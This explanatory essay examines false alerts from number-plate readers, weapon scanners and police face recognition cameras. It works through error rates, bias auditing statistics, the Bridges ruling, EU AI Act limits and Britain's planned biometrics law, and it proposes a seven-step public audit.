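Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars, read their number plates and compare them with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Police departments can also search its national network for a car's past movements.

Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, applies Flock's claimed 99% accuracy to the 20 billion vehicles it scans each month and gets 200 million mistakes. Most would be harmless, because a misread plate causes a false alert only if the wrong reading matches a plate on a list. If one plausible plate number in 10,000 is listed, which is a guess, misreadings would cause about 20,000 false alerts a month, or one per million scans. If one scanned car in 10,000 is also really on a list, 99% of alerts would be for correctly read plates. Plate readers may therefore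 be precise, but police would still make about 20,000 mistaken stops a month if they acted on every alert.

Plate readers can also raise false alarms because of errors in the list they check against, which this calculation leaves out. In June 2026 police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a car reviewer and his wife in a shop car park because cameras had for days been reporting their borrowed Range Rover as stolen. Hoggard (2026) reported the stop in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, and Techdirt's *False positives* explains how it happened. Someone in Los Angeles had reported the New Jersey plate 34 03 DTM stolen. New Jersey prints the middle two digits small, and whoever entered the report left them out. The camera software also ignored the small digits on the Range Rover's plate, 34 10 DTM, so both plates were recorded as 34 DTM.

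The plates matched only because the clerk and the software both mistakenly left out the small digits. As a result, one stolen plate could trigger an alert for any of 100 possible plates. An officer said police were tracking four other cars in Minnesota for the same reason that week.

Officers in Plymouth approached the couple with their hands on their guns and told them Minneapolis police "definitely would've come at you with guns drawn" (Kalmowitz, *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police*, 2026). In Milwaukee, a database error led to a gunpoint stop on a motorway, and the driver, Amber Newell, lost two jobs as a result, according to KSBY (*Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop*, 2026).

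Police can also accuse the wrong person after a correct plate reading. In Columbine Valley, Colorado, they issued Chrisanna Elser a summons for stealing a parcel because a camera had recorded her truck near the scene. She had not been at the scene, and the officer refused to look at video that showed this. Dozens of other vehicles may have passed the same camera, so her truck's presence nearby was weak evidence.

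These cases don't show how common wrong stops are, because none of the reports includes the number of correct alerts. Some of the stops would have been easy to prevent, since anyone can compare two plates character by character, whereas an officer cannot reliably tell a stranger from his lookalike. In Gunnison, Colorado, an officer stopped a mother and two Black teenagers at gunpoint after a dispatcher had twice told him that the car was not stolen, according to The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026). The department apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts. The company says its alerts are only investigative leads, but The Atlanta Focal's *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (2026) describes body camera footage in which officers treat them as sufficient grounds to act. Both outlets are small, though the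 pattern matches the better documented cases.

### Which errors cost most

The next table compares these systems with London's face recognition cameras. An alert counts as useful if it found a civilian's weapon, if RATP passed it to its control room, or if it matched someone on the police watchlist.

| System | False alert rate | False alerts per useful alert | What a false alert brings |
|---|---|---|---|
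| Evolv gate, subway | 4.3% of scans | 10 | A police search |
| Evolv gate, Bronx hospital | 22% of scans | about 144 | A search at the entrance |
| RATP cameras, Olympics | one per camera every 12 days | 150, counting correct but pointless alerts | An operator looks at a screen |
| Flock plate readers | not published | unknown | Anything from a second look to an armed stop |
| London face recognition, 2026 | one in 274,000 faces | 0.006 | A conversation, sometimes a long one |

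About one subway rider in 230 and one hospital visitor in 660 set off a useful alert. All of RATP's cameras together produced 14 useful alerts in 20 days. The base rate for plate readers is unknown.

If an operator takes 30 seconds to dismiss an alert, RATP staff spent about an hour and a quarter for each useful alert, which is a modest amount of time. Plate readers probably have by far the lowest false alert rate of the three newer systems, yet they have done the most serious harm, because police respond to a match expecting an armed car thief.

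Improving the software would reduce that harm only slowly. If stopping an innocent family at gunpoint is 1,000 times as bad as letting a stolen car go, officers should be at least 99.9% sure before they draw their guns, so a precision of 99% is not enough. Following the car for a minute to read the plate and calling the dispatcher to check the record would remove most of the remaining errors without letting many stolen cars escape. An officer who has done both can still stop the car without drawing a gun, unless something other than the alert suggests danger.

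## How to audit a system that flags suspects

The public learned about the errors described so far in different ways. The Metropolitan Police publish a log, American regulators obtained Rite Aid's internal records, and a French law required an evaluation of the Olympic cameras. There is no reliable count for plate readers. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) argues that the risks of face recognition treating groups unequally are often judged implicitly and seldom measured and reported. An operator who wants to measure these risks has to plan for it before switching the system on, because some of the necessary numbers cannot be recovered afterwards.

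### Seven steps

1. State the targets and the intended response. The operator writes down whom the system is looking for, how many of them it expects to pass, and what staff will do after an alert. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Whether seven in 86 is a good result depends on what the force hoped to achieve, and a forecast made afterwards is worth little.

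2. Count the people scanned, by group. The software can count faces but not describe the crowd. Holgate and Farbey explain that London's system deletes the template of anyone who causes no alert and blurs that person's face on the operator's screen. An observer beside the cameras could instead note the apparent ethnicity, sex and rough age of every tenth passer-by, without recording anybody. A tally of about 2,000 people would put a group's share of the crowd within two percentage points if the true share were 30%. Observers will misjudge some people, so the tally is only an estimate.

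3. Record every alert and its outcome. The record needs the score, the watchlist image, the reason for listing the person, what staff decided from the pictures, and how any encounter ended. People who walked away before anyone reached them belong in it too. Logging the image would show when one bad picture is causing many false alerts, as happened at Rite Aid.

4. Have someone independent verify a sample of "true" alerts. As with false alerts, the College of Policing calls a true alert "confirmed" only when officers have spoken to the person. An outsider should draw a random sample of confirmed and unconfirmed ones and judge the pictures without knowing what the officers decided. In London staff delete each watchlist within 24 hours and most footage within 31 days, so the force would have to keep the pairs of pictures for the audit.

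5. Measure misses by sending known volunteers past the cameras. Breast screening learns of its misses from interval cancers, but a camera operator has to create test cases, as the laboratory did with its 401 volunteers. About 150 passes would measure a detection rate near 89% to within five points. Thirty people walking past five times each are better than five people walking past 30 times, because a face that the software misses once it will probably miss again. The volunteers' photographs should be as old and as poor as the real ones, and some volunteers should wear hats or look at their phones.

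6. Log the cost of each error, including the minutes lost, any search, any use of force, and whether staff made the person leave. The same goes for correct alerts that lead nowhere. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* summarises a study by Karen Yeung and a co-author, Li, who found that London's early trials made no attempt to assess adverse impacts. Suppose each of the 17 people wrongly flagged in London in 2026 lost ten minutes. That is less than three hours in total. If half of the 1,051 alerts marked "no action" involved a five-minute stop, those stops took about 44 hours.

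7. Set stopping rules beforehand. An average London deployment scans about 15,800 faces. At the 2026 error rate, two false alerts in one deployment would happen by chance about once in 600 deployments, so a second false alert is a sensible point at which to switch off and look for a fault. A force also needs a rule for finding nobody. The vans beside London's main-line stations had one true alert per 3,800 faces. A force expecting that yield would have only a 5% chance of getting through 11,400 faces without a true alert. British Transport Police scanned more than 40 times as many without one before extending their trial.

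### What a clean record proves

When the false alert rate f is small, the chance of no false alerts in n independent scans is very close to e^(−n × f), which falls to 5% when n × f is about 3. So after n scans without a false alert, one can be 95% confident that:

f is below about 3 / n

If an error never appears in n checks, its rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that its false alert rate is below one in 300,000, a police force would therefore need 900,000 scans without a false alert. Similarly, if an auditor checks 300 alerts recorded as true and finds none wrong, the share of wrong ones is probably below 1%.

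A small test can show much less than it seems to. At a threshold of 63, Corsight's software raised no false alerts in the National Physical Laboratory's 3,988 walks, which were checked against a list of 180,000 images. The laboratory converts this to a false alert rate below one in 20,000 for a list of 18,000. The rule of three supports only an upper limit of about one in 13,000 for a list of that size.

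Even that is too generous if errors depend on the particular face, because ten walks by one volunteer are then closer to one trial than to ten. If none of the 60 black women among the volunteers caused a false alert at a threshold of 63, the share of black women who would cause one against the full list could still be up to 5% by the rule of three. The laboratory classes the software as equitable at this threshold because there were no false alerts to compare.

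### How many errors it takes to see a gap

Suppose the false alert rate is one per 100,000 scans for one group and two per 100,000 for another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (its significance level). With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of scans needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

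The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Here n is 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million scans in each group. Those scans would produce about 24 false alerts in one group and 47 in the other.

The total of about 71 false alerts is more useful to remember than the 2.4 million, because it doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. If both groups pass the cameras equally often and one group's false alert rate is r times the other's, the auditor needs about 7.85 × ((r + 1) / (r − 1))² false alerts in total. London had 17 in just over nine months of 2026, and Greater Manchester, whose register appears below, had two in ten months.

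| Gap between the groups | False alerts needed | Time at London's pace | Time at Greater Manchester's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 196 | 9 years | 82 years |
| 2 times | 71 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 3 times | 31 | 17 months | 13 years |
| 4 times | 22 | 1 year | 9 years |

The formula is rough for small counts, and unequal groups or repeated errors on the same people would lengthen these times. London's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 could point to a disparity only because eight of them involved black people, and a twofold gap would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

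*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* quotes the Metropolitan Police as saying that at some settings its algorithm shows "no statistical significance between demographic performances". Any algorithm would pass such a test at a strict enough setting.

Lowering the threshold gives the auditor more errors to analyze. In the laboratory's test of the NEC software, 33 volunteers had a false alert at a threshold of 0.56 and none did at 0.64. With 33 people flagged, a statistical test has a good chance of detecting a threefold gap between two groups of equal size. The auditor then has to assume that a gap at 0.56 would persist at 0.64, which is plausible because black volunteers' share of the false alerts in the Corsight test did not shrink as the threshold rose.

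Forces could also pool their data. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition, according to POST. The analyst should compare racial groups within each force and then combine the comparisons. If the raw results are simply added together, and the force with the worst software also polices the area with the largest black population, the total will show a racial gap even if each force's software has the same error rate for every group.

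### One false alert in 1,000

The College of Policing bases its guideline of a false alert rate of 0.1% or less on operational experience up to 2022. London had ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, but the guideline would have allowed more than 3,100. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, could therefore have fallen to 40% without breaching the guideline.

The deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, where seven of the eight alerts were wrong, also met the guideline.

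The laboratory judges fairness by the same figure. At a threshold of 45 and with 1,800 images, it therefore rates Corsight's software as equitable, even though the false alert rate for black women is about 40 times that for white people.

A fixed limit on the false alert rate fails because it ignores how many targets there are. A police force could meet a minimum precision by adding people who regularly walk past its cameras to its watchlist, without stopping any fewer innocent people. A minimum detection rate would encourage a low alert threshold.

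A better standard starts from the number of false alerts the operator will accept for each true one, which follows from the cost ratio and the intended response. Suppose a force accepts one false alert for every ten true ones. London's cameras produce about one true alert for every 1,500 faces, so their false alert rate would have to be below one in 15,000. Greater Manchester's produce one for every 2,400, so their limit would be one in 24,000. On the station concourses, where there were no true alerts, any false alert would have exceeded the limit. The force should apply the limit to the worst-affected group as well as to the average, and should report the number of people wrongly stopped, because a large programme can meet the limit and still wrongly stop many people.

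### A minimum public table

The College wants police forces to record their detection and false alert rates and report them to the senior officer responsible. The public needs a version of that report too. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* lists 73 deployments between 21 October 2025 and 22 August 2026, one per row. The totals below are sums of those rows, and the blanks mark figures a full audit would add.

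| Item | Greater Manchester |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 988,024 |
| Faces scanned, by ethnicity, sex and age | not in the register |
| Images on the watchlist | 2,734 to 13,837 |
| Reasons for listing people | not in the register |
| Threshold | not in the register |
| Alerts | 416 |
| True alerts, confirmed | 396 |
| True alerts, unconfirmed | 17 |
| False alerts | 2 |
| Alerts with no classification | 1 |
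| False alert rate | 1 in 494,000 (95% range: 1 in 137,000 to 1 in 4.1 million) |
| False alerts by ethnicity, sex and age | not in the register |
| Precision | 95% to 99.5%, depending on the 18 doubtful alerts |
| Detection rate, from volunteers | not in the register |
| Arrests | 112 |
| Other outcomes | 213 |
| No action | 82 |
| No outcome recorded | 9 |
| Time held, searches and use of force | not in the register |
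| Officers deployed | not in the register |

The cameras were clearly precise, since 95% of alerts would still be right even if all 18 doubtful ones were false. But the false alert rate would then be ten times higher, at one in 49,000. An independent check of those 18 could therefore change the estimated false alert rate far more than the estimated precision.

The register also shows how alerts and arrests changed when the watchlist grew. In the city centre, the force used watchlists of about 3,000 images in six deployments up to 8 December, and of 8,684 to 13,830 images in the 27 deployments after that. Alerts rose from one per 4,300 faces to one per 1,600. The share of alerts that led to an arrest fell from 47% to 25%, while "other" outcomes rose from 23% to 54%. It looks as though the force added many people whom it wanted to check but had no grounds to arrest, though the crowds and the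 season changed as well. A column giving the reason each person was on the list would show whether it did.

The two entries for the false alert rate use different scales, which is a small error. The Manchester Marathon entry, 0.0016 for one false alert among 59,774 faces, is correct as a percentage. The city centre entry, 0.039 for one among 26,983, is about ten times too high. Readers can correct this because the raw counts are also given. If a force published only its rates, readers could not spot such mistakes.

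### The duty to test for bias

British law already requires part of this audit. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition, and in *R Bridges v CC South Wales* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled mostly in his favour. It held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place the cameras. It also held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes.

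Bridges complained that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. The Court of Appeal agreed. The lower court had given weight to the lack of evidence of bias, which the appeal judges thought was backwards because the purpose of the duty is to make a public body check for bias.

The force offered a study by one of its officers of 290 alerts raised between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018. He classed the people flagged in 98.5% of the 208 false alerts and 98% of the 82 true ones as "white north European", and saw no bias. The judges replied that he did not know who had walked past without an alert. Without that information, his counts are consistent with bias in either direction. About 205 false alerts were for white people and three for everyone else, so the false alert rates would be equal if everyone else made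 up 1.5% of the crowd. If they made up 10%, the system wrongly flagged white people at more than seven times the rate of others. If they made up 0.5%, it wrongly flagged the others at about three times the rate of white people.

The officer also reported virtually no difference between the sexes, although 34% of the alerts on men were true and only 18% of those on women. The gap arose partly because many of the women's false alerts matched just two people on the list. The vendor calls people whose faces match so easily "lambs".

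The force could not have known the make-up of the crowd because its system had deleted that data. The judges considered the deletion a crucial safeguard, but did not accept that it excused the force from testing the software some other way. An auditor can test the software on volunteers who consent to researchers keeping their data, as the laboratory did, or have an observer tally the crowd's make-up.

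In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had to take reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial and sex bias, and rejected three arguments for not doing so. Human review was not enough, since people also make mistakes in identifying strangers. The vendor's refusal to reveal its training data was understandable, but the force could not delegate its duty to the vendor. The fact that the deployments were a trial made the duty more pressing, if anything.

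The ruling has limits. The duty concerns the process, so a force that tests its software, finds a disparity and weighs it seriously may still be acting lawfully. The duty also binds only public authorities, which leaves out most shops. And the judges rejected Bridges' argument that the cameras were disproportionate. In their view, the effect on a passer-by whom nobody stops is negligible, and it does not become more serious because many others are affected in the same way. Holgate and Farbey repeat that this was a question of "judgment not multiplication". That may be right for people scanned without an alert, but nobody can judge whether a threshold is acceptable without multiplying the harm of a wrongful stop by the number of people wrongly stopped.

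A court is unlikely to audit such a system. In the 2026 case brought by Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the High Court refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras, because the only question was whether the policy was lawful.

### The European Union's limits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 restricts the purpose of a search more than its error rate. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using real-time face recognition and similar remote identification in public spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. They may use it to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

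A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police may request approval within 24 hours of starting. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for. London's lists of some 18,000 people, which include people obeying court orders, would be hard to fit within these rules.

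Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote identification system unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Member states and the EU can exempt police and border forces where they consider the requirement disproportionate. It is part of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to December 2027 at the latest.

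In the earlier example of a million passers-by and 100 targets, one checker left 60 true alerts and 37 false ones, a precision of 62%. If a second, equally good checker judged independently and both had to agree, about 40 true alerts and eight false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 84%, but the system would find only about 40 of the 100 targets. If a strong resemblance fooled both checkers equally, the second would add nothing. Real pairs of checkers probably fall somewhere in between, and an operator can find out where by slipping known false matches into their work.

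### Britain's planned law

The UK has no statute specifically on police face recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 until 12 February 2026 and published its response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), on 4 November. The government promises a law covering the police and other public bodies, and a single independent regulator to take over the work of the existing ones.

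According to the Home Office, the law will require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The regulator could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. Separate codes of practice for the police and for businesses, including shops, will follow.

Police will also have to limit the cameras to occasions when officers believe wanted people "could be present". That wording would exclude very little, since London's cameras find somebody on the watchlist almost everywhere police use them. A rule requiring police to forecast the number of true alerts, and to explain a large shortfall, would be harder to satisfy automatically.

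The usefulness of the testing requirement will depend on the size of the tests. The same announcement describes a new algorithm for searching stored images as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". No finite test can prove that an algorithm is without bias. A test can show that any gap in error rates between groups is probably smaller than some figure, and the public would need to know that figure and the number of errors it is based on.

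In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plan but said it leaves open who will judge whether a technology works, how national standards will emerge, how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the regulator will have enough money. Webster wants the regulator to have powers to audit and inspect, and said he had seen police forces using the cameras in different ways. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the details, before Parliament. A week later, in *New inquiry* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee announced that it would examine whether police technology delivers the benefits forces expect.

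### Objections from the police

Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, thinks the danger is too much regulation. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he says there were 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, none of which led to an arrest, and that trained officers review every alert. He also says about 80% of Londoners support the cameras.

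The false alert figure is impressive, and outsiders can take it seriously because the force publishes its counts. But it leaves out the misses, which groups the false alerts affected, and the stops of correctly identified people that produced no result. The case for scrutiny is also stronger for forces new to the cameras, which have no such record, and the government is paying to triple the number of vans.

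The cost of an audit is modest for a large police force. Thirty members of staff can each walk past a camera five times in a few hours of combined staff time. The expensive part is a laboratory test of how errors differ between groups, but one laboratory can serve every force because it can reuse its footage for each new product. A single supermarket could not afford any of this, so the chain or the vendor should be responsible for the audit. The amount of checking should depend on what staff do after an alert, so a system that prompts an employee to look at a screen needs less than one that sends armed officers.

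Forces may also argue that publishing too much helps criminals avoid the cameras. That is a good reason to keep watchlist names secret, and perhaps the place and time of future deployments beyond the notice police already give, but a weak one for withholding results. London's log already lists the threshold, list size and location of every past deployment, and the force still made about five arrests each time. A wanted man who learns that the cameras miss a fifth of their targets gains little he could not have guessed, and he can already hide his face under a hat. The force's refusal to tell Zoë Garbett how many officers attend a deployment is harder to defend, since a yearly average would reveal nothing about any particular day.

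An auditor doesn't need to see inside a vendor's model, which the vendor has a legitimate interest in protecting. The laboratory needed only pictures of known people to test three companies' products. Before paying for a system, a buyer can add a contract clause that allows such tests and the publication of their results.
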